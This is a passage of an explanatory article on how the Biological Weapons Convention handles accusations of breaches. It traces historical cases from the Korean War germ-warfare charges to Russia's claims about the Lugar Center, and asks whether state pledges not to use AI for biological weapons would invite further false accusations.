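# False accusations of biological weapons violations, and whether pledges on AI would invite more of them

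## What the Biological Weapons Convention forbids and how one member can accuse another

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. Any state party (a country that has joined the treaty) can accuse another of breaking it. In 2022, Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories, and the UN Security Council rejected its call for an inquiry that November. The episode is relevant to the newer question of whether a state's promise not to use artificial intelligence to develop biological or chemical weapons would give its rivals one more thing to accuse it of breaking.

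Much of the trouble with such accusations comes from the wording of the ban in the 1972 treaty and from what the treaty leaves out.

### The ban and the general purpose criterion

The convention has fifteen articles, and nearly every country belongs to it. It had 189 states parties according to *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological … Weapons* (2025), a background paper by the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the small UN office in Geneva that serves the treaty's members. Under Article I, the central ban, members may never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or keep biological agents or toxins (poisons that living things make) of types and in amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also may not have weapons, equipment or means of delivery designed to use such agents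 for hostile ends.

Under Article I, whether a stock of bacteria is legal depends on its purpose and on whether its type and quantity fit that purpose. Arms-control specialists call this the general purpose criterion. The article does not list forbidden organisms.

The criterion covers agents that nobody could have listed in 1972, such as the products of genetic engineering. At review conferences, which take place about every five years, members have agreed that Article I applies to the new science too. The BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (1996) extends the ban to agents "naturally or artificially created or altered" and to their components, and treats any hostile use as a breach of Article I, although the article does not mention use. The ban therefore covers a toxin designed with an AI model just as it covers a toxin from a castor bean.

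The drawback of this flexibility is that a laboratory's purpose is hard to see. Scientists testing an anthrax vaccine need virulent bacteria because they eventually have to expose vaccinated animals to them. Scientists working on a weapon may want the same strain, the same incubators and some of the same animal experiments, since they also need to know what dose kills. Only the vaccine work is lawful, but an inspector who opened the freezer would find the same vials in both cases.

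A laboratory's contents can still be useful evidence. Tonnes of dried anthrax would be very hard to explain as part of a vaccine programme, and a spray tank built to spread the powder would break the separate rule on weapons and equipment. But most laboratories that attract suspicion hold vials, and neither vials nor an empty freezer can prove guilt or innocence. Bacteria multiply, so a small stock can become a large one, and staff can destroy or move a culture before visitors arrive. This means even an innocent laboratory cannot fully clear itself by letting visitors in.

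Article I bans the development of biological weapons but does not mention research, and the treaty does not specify where research ends and development begins. It also sets no figures for the amounts that count as peaceful, so each government judges for itself. This ambiguity affects defensive work most. A scientist preparing a treatment may study how an attacker could make a pathogen deadlier, and an outsider could easily mistake that study for weapons development. Research, equipment and knowledge that can serve either peaceful or hostile purposes are called dual use, a term that covers a great deal of biology.

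### A treaty without inspectors

Unlike the treaty that bans chemical weapons, the BWC has no international organisation to carry it out. Its four-person support unit organises meetings, helps countries to join and collects reports, but has no power to inspect anything.

In 1991 members set up a group of government experts to study possible verification measures, and in 1994 a special conference created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a binding protocol. By May 2001 its chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed passages into a 218-page compromise. The protocol would have required yearly declarations of biodefence facilities, visits to randomly chosen sites, and investigations by an independent body when one member accused another. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the text and the talks collapsed, as Whitehair and Brugger reported at the time in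 an article for the Arms Control Association.

One of the American reasons concerns false accusations, but the US negotiator Donald Mahley (2001), in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, began with the number of sites to inspect. The chemicals used to make chemical weapons come from a limited set of recognisable factories, so inspectors can list the factories, visit them regularly and grow suspicious of any that a government failed to declare. They can't make such a list for biology, because almost any biological facility of some size could switch to weapons work. Mahley put the relevant sites in the United States alone in the thousands, if not the tens of thousands. Inspectors would visit a random sample of a more or less random sample, mostly in countries that were unlikely to cheat.

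Mahley also argued that visits could do harm. A company or a biodefence laboratory would have to invoke the protocol's confidentiality rules to protect its secrets, and doing so might draw suspicion. Countries or competitors with an agenda could then raise "unfounded allegations". The accused could refute these only by giving up commercial or security information, and a private firm would probably be harmed before it could refute them.

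Mahley's worry that inspections can lead to false charges is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a treaty without inspections would produce fewer of these charges. Russia made its case in 2022 without an inspection report. The protocol would at least have let an accused country call in an independent body, though the case of the anthrax freezer suggests that such a body might have settled little.

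Opinion on the American decision to reject the protocol has been divided from the start. In *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, Pearson, Dando and Sims called it "a huge mistake" that rested on illogical assessments. Ward (2004) argued in *The BWC Protocol* that the negotiations would have reached an impasse anyway, because some participating states had wanted all along to weaken the convention. Nothing has replaced the protocol. The 2022 review conference set up a working group on strengthening the convention, and compliance and verification were still among its seven topics when CBW Events (2026) previewed the group's August 2026 session.

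### The annual reports

What members have instead is an exchange of paper. In 1986 they agreed to send one another yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures, in order to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". The reports are due by 15 April and cover the previous calendar year. On the current forms a government describes:

- its research centres and laboratories, and its national biodefence programme
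- unusual outbreaks of disease
- its policy on publishing results
- its laws and regulations
- any past offensive or defensive weapons research
- its vaccine plants

Participation has been rising. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the record for a single round was 113 reports, and 108 governments had already reported by 12 September 2025. Even so, many of the 189 parties do not report.

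A confidence-building report can help an accused state. If a government declared a laboratory years ago, along with its funding and the pathogens it handles, a rival will find it harder to present the laboratory as a secret discovery. The report cannot show that the declaration is complete or true, since governments write about themselves and no treaty body checks the result. *BWC confidence building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, lists low participation, doubts about completeness and accuracy, a lack of analysis and restricted access among the system's weaknesses. On the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *CBM Report Submissions* page, the public can open a country's report only if that country has agreed.

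A speaker at a United Nations meeting on 14 August 2025 noted that members last changed the forms in 2011, and then only slightly. They have no heading for biological design done on a computer, though a government could describe such work as part of its biodefence programme.

### From a question to a complaint

A government that suspects another of a breach has several ways to pursue it, which differ in who can use them and what they can settle.

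The simplest way for a member to raise a suspicion about another is to ask it directly. Article V obliges members to consult one another and to cooperate in solving any problem with the treaty, and one foreign ministry can write to another without involving anybody else. Since 1991 members have also agreed to give a "specific, timely response" to any charge that they have broken the treaty, but they set no deadline and named no one to judge whether the response is good enough.

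If letters do not help, a government can call for an Article V consultative meeting. The treaty text has no procedure for this, so the review conferences built one. In 1980 they established that any state party may request a meeting of experts open to all members, as a paper by the United Nations (2018) records. The conferences of 1986 and 1991 then worked out the details, a history that The Trench's *Maintaining treaty integrity in the face of biological disinformation warfare* (2022) summarises. Under the rules of the 1991 BWC Review Conference, it goes like this:

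1. The accuser may hold talks with the accused first, but does not have to.
2. The accuser sends a request to the depositaries, the three governments that look after the treaty: Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.
3. The depositaries inform all members immediately and, within 30 days, hold an informal meeting to settle the arrangements.
4. The formal meeting opens within 60 days of the request. The states that take part share the cost.

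Nobody vets the evidence before the meeting opens. A well-documented suspicion and an invented one get the same hearing on the same timetable.

The meeting can discuss the problem, suggest ways to clear it up with the help of technical experts, and start UN procedures. It cannot send anyone into a laboratory against the host government's will.

These consultative meetings aim for consensus, and diplomats usually describe them as deciding that way, but the formal rules also allow a vote. The meetings follow rule 28 of the review conferences' rules of procedure. In the version that the BWC Review Conference (2001) annexed to its report, delegates must first exhaust every effort at consensus. If a matter of substance still comes to a vote, the president postpones it for 48 hours and tries again for agreement. After that, a two-thirds majority of those voting is enough, as long as it includes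 a majority of all the states taking part, so no single country formally has a veto. Members have held two such meetings, in 1997 and 2022, and both ended without agreement on the charge, according to Think Global Health, an online magazine. Even if a meeting did reach a verdict, two-thirds of the delegations could be wrong about whether the accusation was true.

Under Article VI, a state party that finds another in breach may lodge a complaint with the UN Security Council. The complaint should include all possible supporting evidence. The Council may then order an investigation, and every member of the convention has undertaken to cooperate with it. The 1996 BWC Review Conference held that members should, as a rule, address such problems through Article V, but Article VI does not require a consultative meeting first.

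The Council has no duty to investigate. It is a political body, and each of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a resolution. A complaint against one of the five, or against a close ally, can therefore fail whatever its merits. During the treaty negotiations, someone suggested that the five give up the veto for such investigations, but the suggestion was not adopted. The UN Charter might help, because it requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on the peaceful settlement of that dispute. There is a strong legal case that this rule would normally cover an inquiry under Article VI of the Convention, but the Council has rarely applied it since its early years.

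The veto doesn't help an innocent permanent member either. If the member blocks an inquiry, its accuser can claim publicly that it has something to hide.

Outside the convention, the UN Secretary-General can also investigate reports that someone has used chemical or biological weapons, at the request of any UN member state. Kazakhstan (2024), a working paper that proposed a new agency for the BWC, traces this mechanism to a 1987 General Assembly resolution. The Security Council encouraged such investigations in 1988, and the General Assembly endorsed technical guidelines for them in 1990. The mechanism allows experts to investigate on site, but it covers only alleged use. A government that accuses a rival only of developing a weapon has to rely on Articles V and VI.

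### False, mistaken, unproven and true

Suppose one government accuses another of turning the anthrax in that freezer into a weapon. If the laboratory is innocent, the accusation is false whatever the accuser believed. An accuser who knows that the laboratory makes vaccines is spreading disinformation, while one whose analysts misread an order for fermentation tanks has made a mistake, perhaps an honest and even understandable one.

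"Unproven" describes the state of the evidence, and an unproven charge may still be true or false. Diplomatic argument can easily blur this distinction. When a consultative meeting ends without agreement, or a complaint fails in the Security Council, the outcome shows at most that the accuser did not persuade enough governments. Calling the charge false requires further evidence, such as evidence that the accuser's documents are forged, or that they are genuine but do not support the accuser's reading of them. To call it *knowingly* false, one also needs evidence of what the accuser believed, which governments do not usually publish.

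The treaty's procedures were not designed to draw these distinctions, and a determined accuser can exploit this. In *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, Jean Pascal Zanders (2023) regards the Russian charges of 2022 as manifestly false and points out that Russia kept adding new ones, so that Ukraine and the United States could never adequately answer them. This tactic works whether or not the accuser is sincere, as long as the accuser can keep finding activities that look suspicious to an outsider.

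### AI-biology research and the AI disavowal

One possible source of accusations is AI-biology research, the use of AI models to study, predict or design biological molecules and organisms. Governments now pay for such work in the name of defence. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), for example, announces a British laboratory, with up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments, that will use AI to strengthen the country's resilience to biological threats. The problem of the freezer can arise here without any virus on the premises, because a model that predicts how a virus might escape a vaccine is useful both to people who improve vaccines and to people who want to defeat them.

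An AI disavowal is a state's unilateral public promise not to use AI to develop biological or chemical weapons. The promise is new in singling out a method, but its biological half adds nothing to a BWC member's legal duties, since Article I already bans biological weapons whatever tools their makers use.

No state appears to have made such a disavowal as of December 2026, though one could have gone unnoticed in a speech or joint statement. Several governments have made related statements. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would use AI to help uphold the ban on biological weapons, an announcement welcomed by NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit). This was a plan to enforce the ban on everyone and included no promise about America's own conduct. A year later a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about the risk that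 AI might help to make biological weapons. In his answer, which appears in Yicai's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？* (2026), the spokesman talked about preventing misuse and keeping AI safe and controllable, but made no specific pledge.

Others have proposed commitments that no government has yet made on its own. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, published in August 2026 by the Washington think tank CEPA, describes a political commitment not to pursue research that uses AI to develop advanced biological weapons, and says the presidents of China, Russia and the United States would all have to back it. Stanciuc's *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (2026) reports that the head of the AI company Anthropic proposed a ban on AI bioweapons to the UN Security Council on 23 September. The next day, as Trump and Xi Jinping met, NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* still described a "leadership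 vacuum" on AI, especially on biological weapons.

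## Accusations before 2022

States accused one another of germ warfare long before anyone proposed pledges on AI. One of them, the United States, also pledged to give up biological weapons without waiting for a treaty. These older cases show where such accusations come from, how long they last and what became of the US pledge.

### Germ warfare in Korea

On 22 February 1952, during the Korean War, North Korea's foreign minister told the United Nations that American aircraft had dropped insects carrying plague, cholera and other diseases. China repeated the charge the same day. By 8 March its foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, had claimed that 448 American aircraft had spread such insects over north-east China in less than a week. *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons* (Leitenberg, 2016) reports that the story took up a quarter of Soviet media coverage for a month that spring.

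The suspicion was understandable. Japan had used biological weapons in China during the Second World War, and the United States had afterwards shielded the officers responsible. Epidemics were also common in the region.

The accusers offered as evidence photographs, insects, confessions by captured American airmen, and the reports of two visiting commissions that Soviet front organisations had set up. The second commission, under the British biochemist Joseph Needham, published 669 pages, but Needham admitted to the press that it had done no fieldwork of its own. China and North Korea turned down repeated offers of an inquiry by the Red Cross and the World Health Organization. Foreign scientists objected that some of the insects do not carry the diseases in question and would have frozen moments after landing. Leitenberg notes that the only biological agent the United States produced before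 the war ended was wheat rust, which attacks crops and cannot make people ill.

In January 1998 the Japanese newspaper *Sankei Shimbun* published extracts from twelve Soviet documents, most of them from the weeks after Stalin's death in March 1953. The historian Kathryn Weathersby translated them and assessed their authenticity in *Deceiving the Deceivers*. In the documents, Soviet advisers describe helping the North Koreans create false plague areas, arrange burials and obtain plague and cholera bacteria. On 2 May 1953 the Soviet government resolved to tell Mao Zedong that it had been misled and that the accusations were "fictitious". It recommended that China and North Korea drop the matter, and they did.

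These papers are open to doubt. A researcher copied them by hand in a Moscow archive, so the copies have no stamps or signatures. Lavrentiy Beria, the security chief, had collected the advisers' statements for use against a rival, and Soviet security officers were practised at extracting false testimony. The witnesses also contradict one another on whether explosions went off near a visiting delegation. Weathersby still finds the papers credible, because their contents fit together in ways that would be very hard to forge and the whole Soviet leadership acted on them. She does not believe the claim that Moscow had been misled, since Stalin had helped to manage the campaign.

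Later evidence supports her. In 2010 a Russian archive published Mao's long cable to Stalin about the alleged attacks; the 1998 set had contained only a fragment of it. Leitenberg also reports an agenda sheet and a register from another archive, which confirm that the Soviet leadership discussed the affair on 24 April 1953. *On the Biological Warfare “Hoax” Thesis*, which disputes Leitenberg's account, dismisses the Soviet documents as forgeries, but the later evidence has made that argument much harder to make.

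A memoir by Wu Zhili, who directed the health service of the Chinese forces in Korea, is also evidence against the accusation. In the memoir, which a Chinese journal published in 2013, after his death, Wu recalls that his laboratory found no dangerous bacteria on the first insects and that he could find nobody who had suddenly fallen ill. When he reported this to his commander, the commander called him an American agent. Wu kept his job and helped to produce the missing evidence. One of his assistants spent five days fetching two tubes of plague culture from Shenyang.

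Wu called the affair a "false alarm". Leitenberg thinks that describes at most the first week or so, and that the rest was fraud. Weathersby also thinks it began as a mistake, made by nervous field commanders, and that Mao carried on after learning of the mistake because the charge was useful at home and abroad. If so, the accusation became knowingly false while its wording stayed the same. Leitenberg is less sure that it began innocently, because both governments had already made similar charges in 1951.

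The Soviet ambassador to North Korea lost his post and his general's rank, but China and North Korea have never publicly withdrawn the charge that America used biological weapons. In 2008 a Chinese military historian softened the charge only to saying that "we cannot deny" it.

### Nixon's renunciation and the programme it did not stop

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, dispose of its stocks and confine itself to defensive research. He extended the pledge to toxins a few months later. No treaty required this and he asked for nothing in return, which makes it the closest precedent for an AI disavowal, though it was a bigger step because Nixon had weapons to destroy. By 1973 the stocks were gone, and cancer researchers had moved into part of Fort Detrick in Maryland, the former centre of the weapons programme.

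Nixon's decision helped make the BWC possible, but it did not persuade Moscow. The best-known witness is Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the Soviet programme who defected to the United States in 1992. He wrote in his memoirs that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and had assumed the Americans were hiding their work better. Alibek was a student in 1969, so his account is better evidence of what people inside the programme believed than of what the Politburo thought. The American diplomat and historian Raymond Garthoff later argued that American counter-intelligence officers had added to the disbelief by using double agents to pass the Soviets false reports of a secret American programme.

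The Soviet Union signed the BWC in 1972 and soon afterwards greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network of institutes. Soviet generals wanted the weapons, and ambitious biologists wanted the programme for the money and new genetics that came with it. Given these motives, the government might have expanded the programme even if it had fully trusted Nixon.

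The United States also committed a small breach. In 1975 Senate investigators revealed that the CIA had kept about eleven grams of shellfish toxin against the president's order. This was no sign of a hidden weapons programme, but it showed that a president could make a sincere promise without knowing everything his government had kept.

One accusation about the Soviet programme was true. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a closed industrial city in the Urals. In March 1980 the United States, suspecting an accident at a military laboratory, asked the Soviet Union about the outbreak. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and in 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States with case histories to support that story. Some Western scientists found it plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the US government to give up biological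 weapons.

In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party's chief in the region in 1979, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson was allowed to investigate on site. He and his colleagues worked out where the victims had been in the daytime and found that most had been in a narrow strip running downwind from the military compound. Animals had died along the same line in villages farther out. The wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, shortly before people began to fall ill, and contaminated meat would not have spread the disease along the wind's path.

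The Soviet Union successfully denied a true charge for about twelve years, even though the United States had satellites, émigré witnesses and good reason to ask. The BWC's consultation clause did not help, because the Soviet government lied when the Americans asked. A change of regime and the testimony of defectors helped expose the lie.

As the Cold War ended, the two sides also tried to settle suspicions by visiting each other's sites. In 1991 American and British experts toured Soviet institutes, and that December a Soviet team that included Alibek toured American sites. Alibek came away knowing that the story of a secret American programme was untrue, according to Jean Pascal Zanders's article *Treaties are like roses* (The Trench, 2022). But General Valentin Yevstigneev, who ran the Soviet military's biological weapons directorate, claimed in a 2013 Russian television film that the Soviet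 team had waded knee-deep through debris marked "biological weapons". Leitenberg calls that description a fantasy in *Russian disinformation related to biological weapons, 1998-2021*.

In September 1992 Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed on a fuller system of reciprocal visits, starting with civilian sites and moving on to military ones. Teams visited several civilian plants in 1993 and 1994, but the three governments never agreed on rules for the military sites. Russia demanded strict reciprocity, and the Americans and British had no current weapons sites to offer in exchange. Russian officials also treated an Indiana drug plant as suspicious because the American army had built it in the Second World War to fill anthrax bombs. By the mid-1990s the process had lapsed, and the main Russian military biological institutes, which the Western governments most wanted to know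 about, stayed closed.

### Yellow rain

At about the same time as its correct accusation over Sverdlovsk, the United States made another that was probably wrong. In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced physical evidence that the Soviet Union's allies in Southeast Asia were using mycotoxins, poisons made by fungi. According to NTI, the United States charged that Moscow had supplied the toxins for use against resistance forces in Laos and Cambodia. Refugees, many of them Hmong from the Laotian highlands, had described a yellow substance that fell from aircraft and made people bleed and vomit. In 1982 the State Department put the deaths in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan at more than 10,000.

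The physical evidence was thin. It began with a leaf and a stem from Cambodia, in which a university laboratory found fungal toxins. The same laboratory produced most of the later positive results, while British government chemists tested their own samples and found no toxins. The UN Secretary-General sent two groups of experts to the region, and neither reached a firm conclusion. NTI concludes that investigators must arrive soon after an alleged attack, while the forensic evidence is fresh.

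The yellow spots were full of pollen. Meselson and several colleagues proposed that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which leave the nest in large numbers and defecate in flight. The pollen grains were empty, as they are after a bee has digested them. In 1984 members of Meselson's team went to Thailand, where a shower of bee droppings fell on them. A joint team from the State and Defense Departments interviewed refugees again in Thailand and could not substantiate many of the earlier stories.

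The bees explain the yellow spots well, and no other explanation fits the pollen. They do not explain the refugees' symptoms, which some researchers still argue point to a chemical attack of some kind. Hunger, disease and conventional bombing could explain many of the deaths, but nobody examined the victims in time to determine the cause. The use of a toxin weapon is therefore unproven and, given the failed tests, unlikely.

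Nothing suggests that Haig knew the charge was false. His officials had testimony from frightened witnesses and a positive laboratory result, and the Soviet Union was in fact lying about anthrax. But the officials went public without waiting for other laboratories to confirm the result, and the United States has never withdrawn the accusation. Refugees who had fled a real war were told that they had mistaken bee droppings for poison.

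### The KGB's story about AIDS

There is written evidence of the accuser's intent in the case of AIDS. On 7 September 1985 the KGB, the Soviet security service, sent its Bulgarian counterpart a telegram about its campaign to convince people abroad that AIDS had come from secret Pentagon experiments with a new biological weapon. The historian Christopher Nehring found the telegram in Sofia. The archive of the KGB's foreign service has never been open to researchers. Nehring and Douglas Selvage published the telegram in the Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”*, which takes its title from the East German name for the campaign.

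The story first appeared in July 1983, when *Patriot*, an Indian newspaper that the KGB used as an outlet, printed a letter from an anonymous "American scientist" who claimed that the AIDS germ had come from Fort Detrick. In October 1985 the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* repeated the charge and cited *Patriot* in support (East Carolina University, *Operation Denver*, 2023). A reader who checked the source would have found a foreign newspaper and might have taken it for independent confirmation.

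Jakob Segal, a retired biologist in East Berlin, then supplied a scientific version. He and his wife Lilli argued that American military scientists had made the virus by combining two others, one of which infects sheep. Copies of their study circulated at a summit of non-aligned countries in Zimbabwe in 1986, and the East German secret police, the Stasi, hinted to the Bulgarians that it had helped distribute them. Segal always said he had begun the work on his own initiative. The Stasi destroyed about 90 percent of its foreign intelligence files in 1989 and 1990, so historians cannot tell how far it steered him.

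The KGB built on existing suspicions about the origin of HIV and added a specific place, Fort Detrick. Some gay Americans were already accusing their government, which was slow to respond to the epidemic, of making the virus. Many Black Americans remembered the Tuskegee study, in which public health officials had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. In Africa, the true explanation, that the virus had passed from primates to people there, sounded to many like an attempt to blame Africans.

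A working group in the Reagan administration tracked the story and publicised its origins. In an interview in The MIT Press Reader, *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*, Selvage says this steady exposure caused a backlash against Moscow and pushed it to curtail or at least limit such work. In 1992 Russia's foreign intelligence service admitted the KGB's part.

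By then the story was spreading without the KGB's help. Thabo Mbeki, president of South Africa from 1999 to 2008, came across the Fort Detrick theory and several others on the internet, and rejected the mainstream science of AIDS. His government delayed effective treatment, and The MIT Press Reader reports an estimate that the delay contributed to as many as 300,000 additional deaths. Nobody can say how many of these deaths to attribute to the KGB, because Mbeki also drew on other false theories. Still, the Fort Detrick story seems to have damaged public health more than any other accusation about a nonexistent biological weapon.

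### Cuba and the insects

The superpowers did not take either of their 1980s charges to a consultative meeting under the BWC. Cuba was the first country to call one, in 1997, alleging that an American aircraft had sprayed the island with *Thrips palmi*, a tiny insect that destroys crops.

An American anti-drug plane did cross Cuba, with permission, on 21 October 1996. According to the American explanation, as given in The Trench, the pilot had seen a Cuban airliner below him and released smoke to mark his position. Cuban officials noticed the insects in Matanzas province on 18 December. Cuba made the charge formally at the United Nations in a note of 28 April (Cuba, 1997), and the State Department called the charge "deliberate disinformation". That summer, EPPO's *Further details on Thrips palmi in Cuba* (1997), a notice from the European plant protection organisation, put the infested area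 at about 9,000 hectares, with beans, potatoes, cucumbers and watermelons the worst affected.

About eighty states met in Geneva from 25 to 27 August under a British chairman, Ian Soutar. Some of them doubted that the BWC covers crop-eating insects as well as germs, but they agreed to hear the case without settling the point. Cuba and the United States argued their cases on the first day. Cuba asked for a mechanism to investigate, the United States objected, and the meeting took the request no further.

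In a news report preserved by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Soutar said that the flight and the infestation had both taken place, but that the meeting could not establish a causal link between them. The United Nations' *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) records that some governments thought they had lacked the time to resolve everything, while others thought that holding the meeting was enough to meet the duty to consult. Twelve states then sent written observations. On 15 December Soutar reported that it had "not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion", partly because the subject was so technical and so much time had passed.

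The charge therefore remains unproven, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The insect was spreading in the Caribbean anyway, and the first sighting came two months after the flight. But both governments skipped obvious ways to test the charge. The United States did not ask for a genetic analysis of the insects, which might have shown where they came from, or try to show that the plane's smoke generator could not have released living insects. Cuba did not press it to show this, and did not take its case to the Security Council.

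Zanders thinks the meeting managed the conflict rather well, since the two sides more or less agreed to disagree. This took little effort, and it was possible because Cuba was willing to stop. Five years later, in 2002, the United States made the first of a series of accusations that Cuba had a biological warfare effort of its own, according to NTI's *Cuba Biological Overview*.

### Iraq

The most damaging of these accusations also came from the United States. On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had biological weapons and was making more in laboratories mounted on trucks and railway wagons. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq six weeks later.

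Iraq's past conduct justified the suspicion. Before the 1991 Gulf War it had filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin, and it hid this from UN inspectors until 1995, when their discoveries and the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law forced it to admit much of the truth. It had also destroyed weapons in secret without keeping records that could satisfy the inspectors, so it could not prove its later claim that nothing was left.

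The story of the mobile laboratories came mainly from one Iraqi engineer in Germany, codenamed Curveball. German intelligence officers questioned him and passed summaries to the Americans, who did not interview him themselves before the war. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no such laboratories before the invasion. Afterwards the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, searched the country. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and abandoned the programme by the mid-1990s. An American presidential commission reported in 2005 that Curveball had made his story up, and he admitted it in 2011.

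Curveball lied, but the analysts who relied on him were mostly mistaken rather than dishonest. Several intelligence officers had doubted him before Powell spoke, and people still dispute how far up their warnings went. The war killed well over 100,000 civilians. Its advocates had other reasons for it, including a supposed nuclear programme, so the biological charge was not solely to blame. The charge did much to discredit later American claims about other countries' weapons, and Russian diplomats still bring it up.

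After lying for years, Iraq was telling the truth in 2003 when it said that it had no biological weapons left. By contrast, the Soviet Union lied about Sverdlovsk, and many outsiders believed it.

### Russia's campaign and the Lugar Center

Russia had renounced the AIDS story in 1992, and for some years its officials made few such accusations. Leitenberg dates their return to 1998 and attributes it to retired or serving officers of the old Soviet weapons programme. General Yevstigneev suggested that AIDS came from a foreign military laboratory. A year later he revived an East German and Polish claim from 1950 that American planes had dropped Colorado beetles on potato fields. Another general, Stanislav Petrov, repeated the Korean accusation, although documents that undermined it had been published in Tokyo that same year.

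Leitenberg's chronology runs from 1998 to 2021, and its early accusations came from a variety of people. In 2003 a Russian embryologist said the SARS virus was a laboratory cross between measles and mumps, neither of which is related to it. In 2006 the Communist leader Gennady Zyuganov blamed America for bird flu. Leitenberg thinks both men were speaking for themselves. In 2007 the head of the FSB, the Russian security service, reportedly told President Putin that Western medical centres were developing genetic weapons against Russians. Within months the general in charge of Russia's biological defence troops said there was no official evidence of any country developing biological weapons, which suggests that Russian officials were not all coordinating their statements.

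From December 2009 the accusations centred on a public health laboratory in Tbilisi, the capital of Georgia. The United States was paying for it through Cooperative Threat Reduction, a defence programme that had begun by securing Soviet weapons and later built laboratories in former Soviet republics. The laboratory was named after Senator Richard Lugar, one of the programme's founders. An article in *Pravda* that December claimed that Georgia, which had been at war with Russia the year before, was secretly developing biological weapons.

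The most persistent accuser was Gennady Onishchenko, Russia's chief sanitary inspector. In 2012 he claimed that Georgia had introduced African swine fever into southern Russia as "economic subversion", and a year later he was blaming the American laboratory in Georgia, the Lugar Center. The virus did reach Russia from Georgia, but the Georgian outbreak began in 2007, most likely after pigs ate waste from a ship, and the laboratory did not open until 2011. Onishchenko also had market access to bargain with, and said in October 2013 that Russia still linked the admission of Georgian goods to American military work in Georgia.

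The laboratory's director, Amiran Gamkrelidze, invited him to send experts. According to Leitenberg, nobody replied or came, though the Russian news agency Interfax quoted Gamkrelidze as saying that Russian experts had inspected the laboratory and approved it. Georgian officials later denied that he had said this.

Leitenberg has little doubt that the Russian government knows its charges are false. He is inferring this, since he has no document from that government comparable to the KGB telegram of 1985. The inference is fairly strong in the Georgian case, where officials kept repeating claims that they had declined to check. Some of the charges were also retorts. In July 2013, the foreign ministry raised American biological work near Russia's borders in reply to a State Department report that questioned Russia's own compliance with the BWC. It did much the same in April 2017 (Civil Georgia,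 *Russia Speaks against Medical Research Center in Georgia*, 2017).

The gravest accusation came on 4 October 2018, when General Igor Kirillov, the head of Russia's chemical and biological defence troops, said that the Lugar Center had tested a toxic chemical or a lethal biological agent on people under cover of medical treatment, and that at least 73 had died. *Russia claims US tested bioweapons in Georgia* (Wright and Pandey, 2018) reports that his documents came from Igor Giorgadze, a former Georgian security minister who had fled to Moscow in the 1990s. The patients had received Sovaldi, a licensed hepatitis C medicine that Georgia was then giving to thousands of patients in a national programme. People with advanced liver disease sometimes die during treatment, so a list of deaths does not show that anyone tested a weapon on them. The Pentagon called the charge an invention, and Gamkrelidze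 called it slander.

Georgia had already invited all BWC members to inspect the laboratory. Several countries had hosted such visits, known as peer reviews, since France held the first in 2013. *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives* (2024), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says the 2016 visit to Germany was meant to increase confidence in compliance. Georgia's purpose was similar, but it was the first host to respond to a public accusation of mass killing.

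Nineteen experts and diplomats from 17 countries, together with three observers, visited the site on 14 and 15 November 2018. They saw every part of it, including the rooms that an American army research institute rented, and four of them went into the high-containment laboratory. They questioned staff, asked for documents and compared what they saw with Georgia's annual declaration under the BWC. The size of the laboratories, the number of staff and the pathogens matched the information they had been given. The team found nothing inconsistent with peaceful purposes. A Malaysian official led the drafting of the team's report, and the hosts took no part in the drafting. The report appears in Georgia and Germany's *Building Confidence through Transparency* (2018).

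Filippa Lentzos, one of the observers, gave an independent account in *Transparency visit to the Lugar Center, Georgia* (2018). She described the laboratory as open and professional. She reported that nine American military staff worked there, and that some rooms intended for high containment had failed certification and were used for lower-risk work. She judged the visit exemplary, with reservations. About a dozen journalists were waiting when the bus arrived, and a Georgian deputy minister called the visit a "tool to counter false media propaganda". The visitors had not come for that purpose, and most of the government delegates, who had no instructions to speak to the press, kept quiet. Lentzos also worried that formal interviews, written questions and map coordinates made a friendly visit look like an inspection.

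The visit was good evidence about the laboratory in November 2018. It made several Russian claims hard to believe, especially the claim that Georgians had no access to an American military base. It was much weaker evidence about Kirillov's charge, which concerned what had happened to patients in 2015 and 2016. The hosts had had months to prepare, and the visitors relied on looking around, reading documents and asking questions, without taking samples to test. Georgia and Germany themselves wrote that such visits are "no substitute for verification".

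Russia had declined to take part. According to The Trench, its reason was that peer reviews have no formal status under the convention. Russia and China were among the countries that commented when Georgia presented the results in Geneva that December. One complaint in the discussion was that visits without a robust method could lead to politically motivated conclusions. The criticism has some force, but Russia could have sent its own experts, and the rules required the team to include any divergent views in its summary. Nikolai Patrushev, the FSB's director in 2007, was still accusing the United States of biological weapons work in 2021.

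## How laboratories in Ukraine became the subject of a weapons charge, 2005 to June 2022

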